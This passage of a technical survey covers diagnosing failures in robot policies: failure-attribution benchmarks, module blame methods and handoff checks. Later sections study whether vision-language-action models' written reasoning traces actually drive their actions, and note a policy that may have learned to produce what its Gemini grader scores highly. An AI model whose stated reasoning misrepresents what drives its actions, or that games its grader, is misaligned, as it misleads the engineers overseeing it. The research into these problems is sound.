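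The weak point was the record, which didn't contain the answer, rather than the language model. The notes mostly described the record correctly, and 85 to 89 per cent of the model's answers about matters such as grasping and placing agreed with it. A simple rule applied to the same record got 4, 9 and 3 right on the three task sets.

An alarm only has to separate failing episodes from successful ones, so almost any departure from normal is enough to trigger it. A hovering arm is unusual whether it has misjudged the bowl's position or just lost its grip on the bowl. To identify the cause, the monitor needs a feature that differs between those two cases, and its list may not include one. Ahmed and colleagues report that π0.5's action expert does not represent the stages that would distinguish the failure types in a form a linear probe could read. On the physical robot, features for holding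 the lid came on briefly in attempts where the hand never held it, so the notes did not reliably distinguish failures to grasp the lid from failures to place it.

MIND's alarm also learns only from successes and failures, not from examples of different causes of failure. Training it on causes might help, but someone would first have to determine the cause of every training failure some other way.

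### Separating memory from execution by task design

Researchers can also look for causes by watching how a robot performs on tasks that are each difficult mainly in one way. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten tasks need only routine movements but depend on something the robot saw earlier, such as which cover hides a part after the covers have changed places. In another ten, the robot is told exactly what to do, but the task is physically hard, such as carrying loose balls on a tray. The remaining ten combine both kinds of difficulty. In one, the robot adds ingredients to a pot in an order it has to remember, then switches the stove to keep-warm when the pot reaches the right temperature.

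The table gives success rates for five of the nine systems Huang and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, worked as an agent that called motion tools.

| System | Type | Memory tasks | Execution tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | agent | 52.7% | 39.0% | 12.0% |
| InternW0 | world-action model | 5.4% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.5% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
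| G0.5 | VLA | 1.9% | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 1.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |

Comparisons between rows are not fair, because the agent had a motion planner and the simulator paused while it was processing. Comparing results within a row is more useful for finding out why a system failed. The end-to-end policies do much worse on tasks that require memory. The agent does fairly well on those tasks but completed none of the five execution tasks that require continuous contact or carrying a load.

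The separation is far from complete, because a memory task still requires the robot to handle objects. In one task, the robot unstacks steamer baskets and must then restore their original order. π0.5 succeeded in 14 per cent of episodes and the agent in none. Huang and colleagues suspect that π0.5's training demonstrations included handling the baskets. If so, the agent may have failed more because of its grip than its memory.

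Results on the combined tasks are even harder to interpret, because these tasks are longer than the others and have different content, and because many attempts end before there is anything to combine. In 202 of 300 attempts to build a bridge from blocks, G0.5 never grasped a piece. If each combined task required one independent success of each kind, the agent should complete about 20.5 per cent of them (0.527 × 0.390). It completed 12.0 per cent, which on its own would suggest a specific weakness in combining memory with action, but π0.5 completed 3.6 per cent, more than the 0.4 per cent that the same calculation predicts.

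Changing one thing at a time gives more convincing evidence. Huang and colleagues ran every task instance twice, once in a plain scene and once with clutter, different table surfaces and different lighting. The VLAs kept 86 to 94 per cent of their successes on execution tasks, but π0.5's successes on memory tasks fell from 82 to 23. Because the tasks were otherwise identical, the new appearance must account for most of that loss. This suggests that π0.5's limited memory is tied to how the scenes looked during training.

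### How many failures fixed rules can settle

For three of the systems, Huang and colleagues also assigned a cause to every failed episode. They looked for the first error from which the robot never recovered and gave it one of 21 codes, which cover errors such as a failed grasp or a misremembered item. They first applied fixed rules to the simulator's record of scores and events. A language model then classified the remaining cases using the video and the history of actions or tool calls, and people decided the cases where its classification was uncertain.

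| System | Failed episodes | Settled by rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 (VLA) | 8,470 | 3,230 | 38.1% |
| InternW0 (world-action model) | 8,220 | 2,760 | 33.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 589 | 131 | 22.2% |

The agent's share is the lowest, even though every step it takes is a readable tool call. The rules were applied to the simulator's records, which are equally detailed for all three systems, and not to the tool calls. The percentages therefore measure how often a system's mistakes show up clearly in those records, not how readable the system is, so the agent's low share doesn't weaken the case for transparency.

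Differences in the kinds of mistakes the two systems made explain only a little of the gap. Even among failures of perception and reasoning, the published shares imply that the rules settled about 62 per cent of G0.5's failures but only about 20 per cent of the agent's. A more likely reason is that the agent could give up, and did so in 459 of its 589 failed episodes. If it stops before putting the wrong item on the tray, the scorer has no mistake to record. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two systems also failed on different tasks, which could also contribute to the gap.

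Readable steps did not make the agent's failures easy to classify automatically. Anyone can read a command to move the gripper to a certain pose, but judging whether the pose was wrong requires knowledge of the scene. The agent's log did show that it often gave up after its motion planner had rejected the poses it requested. In 264 of the failed episodes where it gave up, it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend finer motion tools and a retry before stopping. The joint commands from G0.5 contain no comparable clue about why an episode failed.

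The cases that rules can settle may also give a misleading picture of why a policy fails. Among the G0.5 failures that the rules settled, 44.9 per cent were errors of perception or reasoning and 31.8 per cent were errors of execution. Among all its failures, the figures were 27.7 and 41.4 per cent, because a misremembered item is easier to detect from the simulator's records than a clumsy movement. An engineer who relied on the rules alone would have worked on the policy's memory first, although failed or lost grasps were its most common single error. Huang and colleagues caution that even the full attribution classifies the first unrecoverable error and is "not a causal test".

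### Whether people agree about the cause

Researchers usually check automatic attribution against human judgement, which also needs testing. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen. A planner chooses the subtasks, and a VLA carries them out. The VLA completed 80 per cent of single subtasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer tasks.

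For each of the 81 failures, the researchers looked for the earliest error that prevented the system from completing the task and that it didn't correct within three more rounds of planning. If the robot drops a cup, picks it up again and then misses the shelf, the cause is the placement, but if it never picks the cup up, the cause is the grasp. Three reviewers applied these rules to 30 randomly chosen failures and all agreed on 26 (κ = 0.86).

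The reviewers agreed well, but the conditions were favourable. The main categories of planning, navigation and manipulation were broad, and the diagnosis used the simulator's record of where every object was. An AI system had also proposed candidate labels, which may have steered the reviewers towards the same answers.

Planning accounted for 21.0 per cent of the failures, navigation for 25.9 per cent and manipulation for 53.1 per cent. One network, the VLA, carried out both navigation and manipulation, so almost four fifths of the failures occurred in steps it performed. The reviewers could say which step went wrong and often how, for example that the gripper was misaligned, but video and object positions can't show why the network misaligned it.

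### Dividing the blame among modules

An engineer can compare each module's output in a pipeline with the correct value, but only if that value is known. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need it. The method alters the input in a way that shouldn't matter much, such as adding fog to a photograph, and checks whether each module's output stays consistent. The paper calls such a check a metamorphic relation. When fog is added, an object detector must not report new objects, and the objects it still detects must keep their labels and have boxes that overlap the original ones by more than 90 per cent.

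SETA runs the whole pipeline on the original and the altered input, and records what goes into and comes out of every module. A run counts as a failure if any module breaks one of its relations. In slightly simplified form, each module i then gets a failure contribution and a share of the blame:

FCᵢ = (failed runs in which module i broke a relation) / (all failed runs)

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ).

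Suppose a robot's pipeline consists of a detector and a grasp planner, and it has 100 failed runs. The detector broke a relation in all of them and the planner in 60. Their contributions are 1.0 and 0.6, so the detector gets 62.5 per cent of the blame and the planner 37.5 per cent. But the planner may not be faulty, because if fog shifts the detector's estimate of the bowl's position, even a good planner will choose a different grasp.

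Chowdhury and D'Souza recognise that errors travel downstream like this, and they average over many runs to see which modules are most strongly associated with failure. They also acknowledge that the dependencies observed in their traces are not necessarily causal. To show that the planner was not at fault, an engineer would have to rerun it with the correct position, which the interface makes possible.

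SETA can also miss an error entirely, because a module that is consistently wrong breaks no relation. For example, a badly calibrated camera that places every bowl 4 cm too near will do so with or without fog.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for railway inspection, a set of image classifiers and a text reader, but not on a robot arm. In the railway system, a detector finds signs and signals and passes them to specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest blame score under all ten kinds of image corruption listed. The scores for each corruption should add up to one under the formula, but they don't, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

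SETA would be useless for attribution if it treated a whole VLA as one module, because it would attribute every failure to that module. Its relations would still be useful as perturbation tests.

### When every module reports success

In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found failures that did not show up in a modular system's status messages. Their robot has to find a person, greet them, work out which vehicle they want to hear about, move to a good spot and present the vehicle. Separate modules handle these stages, with six handoffs between them. Ten of 20 simulated episodes failed, and in six of those the modules on both sides of the handoff had reported success.

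Four failures occurred between driving to the person and greeting them. The navigation module finished when the robot reached the right position, but the greeting also required the robot to face the person. Each module met its own definition of success, but nobody had written down this requirement for moving from one to the other. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed before the engineers added a check on the robot's heading.

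Another four failures involved the handoff to the presentation. In one, the presentation module itself failed partway through. In the other three, the robot met every written condition but still couldn't start properly, and adding another condition would not have been enough. To present, the robot has to stop within a zone 30 cm wide, but its smallest step is 20 cm. That leaves 10 cm to spare, about as much as the error in its movements. The greeting zone is 40 cm wide, which leaves 20 cm. With one corrective step, the robot was ready to greet in 16 of 20 episodes, but ready to present in only 11 of 15. A more reliable presentation requires smaller steps or a wider zone.

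To diagnose such cases, Li and colleagues don't rely on the modules' reports. They reconstruct the state of the robot and the scene independently at each handoff, compare it with what the modules declared, and match the result to one of five patterns, each with its own repair:

| What the comparison finds | Repair | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| A module reported success, but its result doesn't hold | Change its stopping condition | 1 |
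| The result holds, but the next module's starting condition doesn't | Add the missing condition | 3 |
| Every written condition holds, but the combined step fails | Add an omitted condition, or use smaller steps | 3 |
| The next module fails during its own work | Improve that module | 1 |
| A condition held at the start but lapsed later | Monitor it throughout | 1 |

The system left the tenth failure unlabeled. Li and colleagues ran only eight episodes on the physical robot. Three failed or only partly succeeded, and the automatic attribution matched a human's in two of those three. These samples are too small to show how common such failures are or how accurate the diagnosis is.

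The study still disproves a simple version of the opacity argument, in which an engineer finds a pipeline's fault by reading its log until a value is wrong. At the greeting handoff, the robot's position was correct and the error was in its heading, which no interface included. Once the engineers measured the heading, the problem was obvious, and they fixed it by adding one condition. A single network trained on the whole task has no handoff conditions to forget, but it could still arrive facing the wrong way, and its engineers would have no condition to correct.

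### Repairing a named part

A robot that pours from a cup may fail because it grasped the cup badly or because it moved badly afterwards. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. One module chooses the grasp, and a policy such as π0.5 does the rest of the task while the grasp stays fixed.

They then get their attribution from repeated trials. They hold one grasp constant, run the policy K times with small variations, and compute

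q = successes / K.

If the task usually succeeds with that grasp, they attribute an occasional failure to the policy. If it usually fails and the object slips or drops, they attribute the failure to the grasp. They immediately count a grasp as an error if it covers a part of the object that the task needs free, and they discard ambiguous cases or give them soft labels. They then train a model on these examples to estimate the probability of each cause for a single failure. It might assign 0.1 to an unsuitable grasp, 0.7 to an unstable one and 0.2 to the policy. The failure would then have a weight of only 0.2 when they train the policy, so that the policy doesn't learn to compensate for grasp errors.

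The simulated tests on eight tasks show why the attribution is worth having. π0.5 alone succeeded in 52.5 per cent of episodes on average.

| What the researchers improved | Change in π0.5's average success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Grasp module only | −45.9 |
| Policy only | −25.2 |
| Both, without attribution | +5.6 |
| Both, with attribution | +19.5 |

A clear interface makes it possible to repair one module and leave the rest alone, but the first two rows suggest that this may not be enough, because the policy may depend on the kind of grasp it has seen before. Xu and colleagues conclude that better grasps do not remove the need to adapt the policy that follows them. The last two rows come closest to testing attribution itself, which adds about 14 points. Attribution also helped with the other four learning methods tested.

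On a physical Franka arm, the full system succeeded in 76.8 per cent of 250 trials, compared with 11.2 per cent for π0.5 alone. Success at putting an orange on a tray rose from 10 to 92 per cent, and at pouring from 2 to 54 per cent. Both systems learned from the same 300 demonstrations per task. Xu and colleagues point out that this comparison tests grasp selection and diagnosis-guided training together. They report no physical trials of the grasp module without the attribution, so choosing the grasp explicitly could account for most of the improvement.

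Engineers can also repair the system around a policy without changing the policy itself. After sorting their 81 failures, Wang and colleagues kept the VLA fixed and added support for planning, navigation and manipulation. They gave the planner summaries of demonstration videos and a searchable memory of earlier camera images. For navigation, they had the robot check whether the target was within reach and move its base if necessary. For manipulation, a separate program estimated the target's position from a depth camera and corrected the gripper before it grasped or placed anything. The success rate rose from 19 to 47 per cent, and from 18 to 49 per cent in new episodes of the same tasks. A real robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, up from 5.

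None of this required anyone to understand the VLA. But the correction for manipulation works by adding a position in the robot's coordinates, which the VLA lacks and an engineer can check.

### Repairing the policy itself

If the fault lies inside an end-to-end policy, engineers cannot replace a module, or edit a line of code as they could with an agent that writes programs. They could in principle change the policy's activations, but MIND offers no method of repair, and one of its results shows how such an attempt could backfire. Ahmed and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that reliably predicted movement in one direction. When they forced it to a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent. When they forced on a feature associated with the opposite direction, the share of steps in the first direction rose to 100 per cent, and the task success rate fell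 from 100 per cent to zero. An engineer who saw the arm moving too far in one direction and turned down the feature named for that direction might well have made it move further.

The usual repair is to collect more demonstrations and retrain. Engineers can do this without fully explaining the failure, but it helps to know which demonstrations are missing. The demonstrations for Chen and colleagues' real-arm policy, for example, lacked variety in their layouts. Because the policy uses the same weights for every task, retraining can also change behaviour that was fine before, so engineers have to retest the other tasks.

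Huang and colleagues propose using their failure codes to decide which training demonstrations to record. In one task the robot has to restore a drawing on a whiteboard, and 299 of G0.5's 300 attempts ended before it had lifted the board off its stand. Full-length demonstrations would mostly show later stages that the policy rarely reaches, so they suggest recording many short ones that begin where it gets stuck. They also note that their existing demonstrations contain only successful steps, so none shows the robot trying again after its grasp slips. They have not yet tested whether retraining a policy on such data helps.

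## Whether a policy's written reasoning explains its actions

Some end-to-end policies, including π0.5, write text called a reasoning trace before they act. The same network produces both the trace and the movement. The trace seems to restore a readable step between seeing and moving, but it explains the movement only if the movement depended on it. The evidence on whether it did differs from policy to policy.

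### Embodied chain-of-thought

Language models often solve hard problems better if they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted this to robots. They trained OpenVLA to describe the task, the scene and its next motion before each action. They call the reasoning "embodied" because parts of it refer to the camera image and to the robot's own position. With invented coordinates, a trace in their format for the bowl task might look like this:

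| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| TASK | Put the bowl on the plate. |
| PLAN | Move to the bowl, grasp it, move to the plate, release it. |
| SUBTASK | The bowl is not in the gripper yet, so move to the bowl. |
| MOVE | The bowl is to the left of the gripper, so move left. |
| GRIPPER | (142, 88) |
| OBJECTS | bowl (60, 110) to (104, 150); plate (150, 120) to (205, 160); bottle (20, 40) to (38, 96) |

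The seven tokens that specify the movement come after this. The last two rows resemble a pipeline's interface. They are in pixels, not metres, but an engineer can draw the bowl's box on the camera image and check whether the bowl is inside it.

Software generated all the training text. Object detectors supplied the boxes, and a program worked out the MOVE line from the robot's recorded motion over the next four steps. Google's Gemini language model then wrote the plan and the reasons. Gemini already had a record of the motion, so it was reconstructing why a human operator had moved the arm. The policy learns to imitate the text and the movement together. The MOVE line summarises the upcoming movement, so using it makes that movement easier to predict, but the training doesn't force the policy to use any of the text.

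In 314 trials per policy on a real arm, writing reasoning traces raised the success rate from 44 to 66 per cent with a familiar camera view and from 30 to 64 per cent with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only about subtasks, not positions or motions, reached 48 per cent with either view.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

A higher success rate doesn't show that the text explains the robot's movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced it. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about bowls might improve how a network processes images of bowls, even if the text it writes never affects how the arm moves.

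They define faithfulness formally for a driving policy whose trace z has three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "keep lane" (z₃). In an ordinary reasoning policy, every stage can draw on the observation o, and so can the action a:

π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o).

In a faithful one, each stage depends only on the stage before it:

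π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

The observation now appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the action only through the trace. This means that if a researcher replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the trace, the car has to turn right, whatever the camera images show.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it is probably too strong for a robot arm. "Move left" doesn't specify how far, so the policy still needs the images to reach the bowl's rim. A policy could choose the bowl because of what it wrote, then use the images to steer towards it. That policy would fail the formal condition, even though its trace would correctly explain why it went for the bowl and not the bottle.

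*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test that suits robot arms better. Reasoning counts as actionable if correcting it changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction.

### Why consistent text is not enough

Researchers can't check the formal condition by reading traces, since it concerns what would happen if the text were different. Foutter and colleagues therefore check whether the parts of a trace fit together. They compare five pairs: the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, and both the decision and the justification with the path the car takes. With R = 1 for a consistent pair and R = 0 for an inconsistent one, a trace scores

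F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a),

so a single mismatch makes the score zero.

The paper proves that a faithful policy always scores 1, assuming a perfect judge of consistency. But a policy that scores 1 may not be faithful, because it can write a suitable account while computing the movement some other way. Suppose a policy has learned to reach for where the bowl usually stands, and has separately learned to describe pictures. When the bowl is in its usual place on the left, the policy writes that the bowl is on the left, and the arm goes left. Each pair of text and action matches, but the arm would have gone left without the text.

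Inconsistency isn't proof of unfaithfulness either. The proof assumes that a faithful policy gets each step right. If a policy mistakes a hammer for a screwdriver and picks it up for that reason, it fails the first check because its text describes the scene incorrectly, even though that text explains the movement well.

### Rewarding consistency

Before training anything, Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path. Both had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the second had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An annotator compared their reasoning on 200 samples. The second version's sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator judged its reasoning better, but its driving also often improved where its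 reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

This is only weak evidence of unfaithfulness. The 200 samples are spread over several categories, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. Driving can also improve while the written reasoning stays the same, even if that reasoning is faithful. "Slow down for the cyclist" is compatible with braking well or badly, and the extra training may have taught the model to brake better.

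They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that estimates the probability that each of the five pairs is consistent. They trained it on labels from Gemini, which matched the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. They used Pinocchio's estimates as a reward in training a driving policy, along with a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. The table compares this policy with policies trained with other rewards, on about 20,000 German driving scenes.

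| Reward after the initial imitation training | All five pairs consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Path error only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| A judge's comparison with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Pinocchio and path error | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The method scored 4 and 18 percentage points higher on consistency than the two main alternatives. Foutter and colleagues describe these differences as 4 and 18 per cent improvements in faithfulness, although their own proof shows that consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness. Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and scored the final test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. This is close to Lipton's worry about explanations optimised for an audience.

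A smaller test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, then checked whether the policy's text and path both responded. With Pinocchio, both did in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for the publicly available Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about five scenes against three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement.

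When path and text were scored separately, the Pinocchio policy's path responded suitably in 31.8 per cent of scenes (about 21) and its text in only 18.2 per cent (about 12). So in at least nine scenes, the path changed as it should have but the text did not. Unless the car slowed down for some unrelated reason, the hazard affected its path without going through the written reasoning.

### Rewriting the trace

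The most direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the robot's actions change. Karnik and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that generates its reasoning one token at a time and then outputs a whole chunk of actions at once.

In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in two stages, first on examples of reasoning and then with a reward for completing the task. They argue that the second stage is necessary to link the reasoning to success. Without it, success fell by 32.0 percentage points when the effects of the robot's actions were changed, almost the same as the 31.6-point drop for a policy with no reasoning. But the policy earns the same reward for completing the task even if it ignores its own text, so the second stage can make the reasoning useful for the task without making it a faithful account of how the policy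 chooses its actions.

Karnik and colleagues used the version that had been through both stages. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes under eight conditions, replacing the policy's trace before it produced each movement. Some edits reversed only one type of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". The last column gives the share of edited chunks whose gripper command differed from the one in the original run.

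| Text given to the policy | Task success | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% | n/a |
| A correct trace | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Choice of action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. With 100 episodes, the study could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. But if the policy had followed its text, it would have released whenever it should have grasped and failed almost every task, whereas it succeeded 91 times out of 100.

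The text had some effect, since editing it changed between 18.6 and 26.7 per cent of the gripper commands. But removing the text changed about as many commands as reversing the choice of action, and replacing it with gibberish changed more. The edits had no detectable effect on how close the gripper came to the target. Some of the changes in commands may come from timing. When an edit slows the arm slightly, the gripper closes later than in the original run, so the commands no longer match.

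In a larger set of 1,509 episodes, Karnik and colleagues checked how the gripper moved after the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something. It moved in the stated direction 9.0 per cent of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9 per cent of the time, and moved no more than 2 mm in the other 76.1 per cent. These figures probably make the policy look worse than it is. The researchers identified these intentions by searching for keywords and found them in 81 per cent of all traces, so many of the sentences may describe a later step.

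To improve the reasoning while the robot was working, a second model, TRUST, estimated whether an unfinished trace would turn out correct and steered the policy towards better wording. With steering, the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the success rate went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

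When Karnik and colleagues applied the same method to Alpamayo 1.5, however, the driving changed as intended. In one scene, the model had planned to drive on because of a green light that applied only to traffic going straight ahead. Given a corrected trace that mentioned the yellow arrow for its own lane, it slowed towards a stop. On the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, better reasoning lowered the collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Only the text had changed, so the driving must have depended on it to some extent. But in one of Foutter and colleagues' hazard scenes, the same model generated a written plan to yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

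*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports the opposite result for the driving models it tested. When the researchers inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, the models planned nearly identical paths, as long as they had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Two other 2026 papers develop tests for this question. *VLADriveBench* tests in simulated driving whether reasoning shapes the car's behaviour or merely correlates with it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* includes a control with meaningless text of the same length, to find out whether the policy needs the reasoning's content or just some text.

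### Acting before the reasoning is finished

Another test interrupts the policy and makes it act early. If the action is already the same before the policy has written its reasons, those reasons can't have produced it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, apply this to policies trained with embodied chain-of-thought. They let the policy write the first i parts of its trace, force it to output an action Aᵢ, and compare this with the action A that follows the complete trace:

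AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Suppose the complete trace leads to a movement of 3 cm left and 1 cm down, and the policy would have moved 1 cm left and 1 cm down after writing only its plan. The score is then 2, which means that the rest of the text made a difference. A score near zero means that the policy had effectively settled on the action already.

Duan and colleagues found that the score was notably low when the policy had written nothing, although it should be high at that point because all of the reasoning is still to come. They think this is because the policy started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning, so it can probably still go straight from image to movement. This also makes the higher scores for partial traces harder to interpret. The policy never had to act on half a trace during training, so the unfamiliar format might change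 the action as much as the missing content does.

Fast ECoT is designed mainly for speed, but the way it saves time weakens the link between text and action. The original method took about five seconds per step on one graphics card. Because the plan hardly changes between steps, Fast ECoT reuses the previous trace and generates the new text and action in parallel. This cut the time to 2.2 seconds, and average success on LIBERO rose from 70 to 80 per cent. A faster version, which updates the text in the background, took 0.7 seconds but scored lower on faithfulness. In both versions the action comes from earlier text, so an engineer reading the log after a failure has to match each movement with the trace the policy had when it computed that movement, not the one written at the same moment.

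The order of the output also matters for policies that announce their next action. Wulff and colleagues, whose model produces a sentence along with each action, found that the actions were slightly more accurate when they came before the sentence than after it. When the action comes first, the sentence can't have influenced it, though it may still warn a person standing nearby.

The accuracy results are weak. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the recorded movement and 0 means no relation, the actions scored 0.04 when they came before the sentence and 0.01 when they came after it. In the best case, training the model to produce sentences as well as actions raised the score from 0.01 to 0.16. Wulff and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that the sentence matches what the robot then does.

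### Training on reasoning without writing it

If reasoning improves a policy but often has little influence on its actions, the benefit must come from something else. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the same demonstrations and reasoning text but used the text differently. One policy first learned to write the reasoning, then learned to act. Another learned both together, with the reasoning randomly left out of some examples. Neither wrote any reasoning while controlling the robot.

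| Training | Writes reasoning while working | 90 simulated LIBERO tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | no | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then actions | no | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both, with reasoning sometimes left out | no | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, a policy that wrote nothing did as well as one that wrote a full reasoning trace. On the real arm, learning from the reasoning text accounted for up to 19 of the 27 percentage points gained. Adding blank tokens in place of reasoning lowered the simulated results by about four points, so extra computing time doesn't explain the benefit. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues conclude that learning to produce the text gives the network better internal representations for choosing actions.

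Writing out the reasoning did help on the real arm, where the tasks were more varied. The policy trained with some reasoning left out tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles, and the full traces contained bounding boxes for objects and reasons for each motion that could have prevented these errors. Some of that text probably guided the arm. But the researchers also show episodes in which the robot succeeded even though its trace contained incorrect or invented details.

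### Checking the action against the plan

A developer can also accept that a policy may not follow its text and add a program that checks whether it does. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to write a list of steps, what it had finished, and what to do next. On familiar tasks with their smallest dataset, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't match the plan. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese when the plan was "pick up the soup".

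In the paper's method, SEAL, the policy proposes ten movement sequences for the current step of the plan, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. A separate vision-language model then compares each predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that the model judges to match. SEAL raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar tasks. Every method did badly when the camera view and background were changed, but SEAL still succeeded in 45 per cent of episodes, over 17 percentage points more than the next best.

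Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between the plan and the outcome a lack of faithfulness, but Foutter and colleagues would call it inconsistency. SEAL doesn't show why the policy proposed a given movement, but it does make the plan affect which movement the checker accepts. The checker's decisions are also easy to record, so an engineer can see, for example, that it rejected nine sequences and accepted the tenth.

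The test conditions were favourable because the researchers predicted each outcome with copies of the simulator that the robot was working in, which made the predictions almost perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The vision-language model can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, and it cannot choose a good movement if none of the ten proposals is good. If the plan is wrong, the method would select the movement that best carries out the wrong plan.

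### What an unfaithful trace is still good for

Zawalski and colleagues report that a policy's written reasoning and its actions often correlated strongly in practice. They do not claim that the reasoning is a complete explanation, and they point out that a policy could write one plan and carry out another. In their example, a robot failed to pick up a screwdriver and reached instead for a hammer, which its reasoning had labelled as the screwdriver. If the robot had been running OpenVLA without reasoning, an observer would have had only a video of the arm reaching for the wrong tool.

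Zawalski and colleagues also tested whether people could use the text to correct the robot. On the hardest tasks, where the policy succeeded only 32 per cent of the time by itself, a person could interrupt once per episode with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT used the comment to rewrite the trace, and the policy continued with the new version for five steps. They report that success rose by 48 per cent. Policies without reasoning, which received the same comments as part of their instruction, benefited less. This suggests that their reasoning policy used its trace more than DeepThinkVLA did.

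Zawalski and colleagues give examples of traces that point to the real cause of a failure, but they don't count how often this happens. Errors in a trace can also mislead an engineer. In the DeepThinkVLA traces that Karnik and colleagues tested, about 31 per cent of the claims about what the gripper was holding were wrong. They deliberately built their data from scenes where the policy contradicted itself, so errors are probably less common in ordinary use. Still, a policy that often writes something false and succeeds anyway will sometimes write something false and fail for an unrelated reason.

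An engineer can test a suspicious line in the written reasoning. For example, if the trace of a failed grasp puts the bowl's bounding box too far to the left, the engineer can correct the box, return the arm and bowl to their starting positions, and run the policy again with the new text. If the gripper now closes on the rim, the wrong box probably caused the miss. If it closes on the same empty spot, the policy wasn't using the box.

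## Why training the whole system at once should perform better

Engineers accept policies that are hard to diagnose because they expect them to perform better than modular systems. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) says that modular self-driving systems accumulate errors, lose information between modules and optimise conflicting objectives. Another reason is that, throughout the history of AI, learning methods that use more data and computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on hand-built structure. These arguments have different premises, so one can be right about a particular robot while another is wrong.

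### Information lost at the interface

Suppose a robot has to pick up folded cloths, and its perception module passes the planner only each cloth's position. A soft cloth needs a pinch from above, and a stiff one needs a scoop from the side. The camera image shows whether a cloth is soft or stiff, but the planner doesn't receive the image. If both kinds are equally common, even a perfect planner will choose the wrong grasp half the time.

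The general rule is the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. Let S be the facts about the scene that determine the right movement, O the camera image, and Z what the interface passes on. If the perception module computes Z from O alone, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; O),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the image reveals one bit about softness and the position reveals none. The two sides are equal only if Z keeps everything in the image that bears on S.

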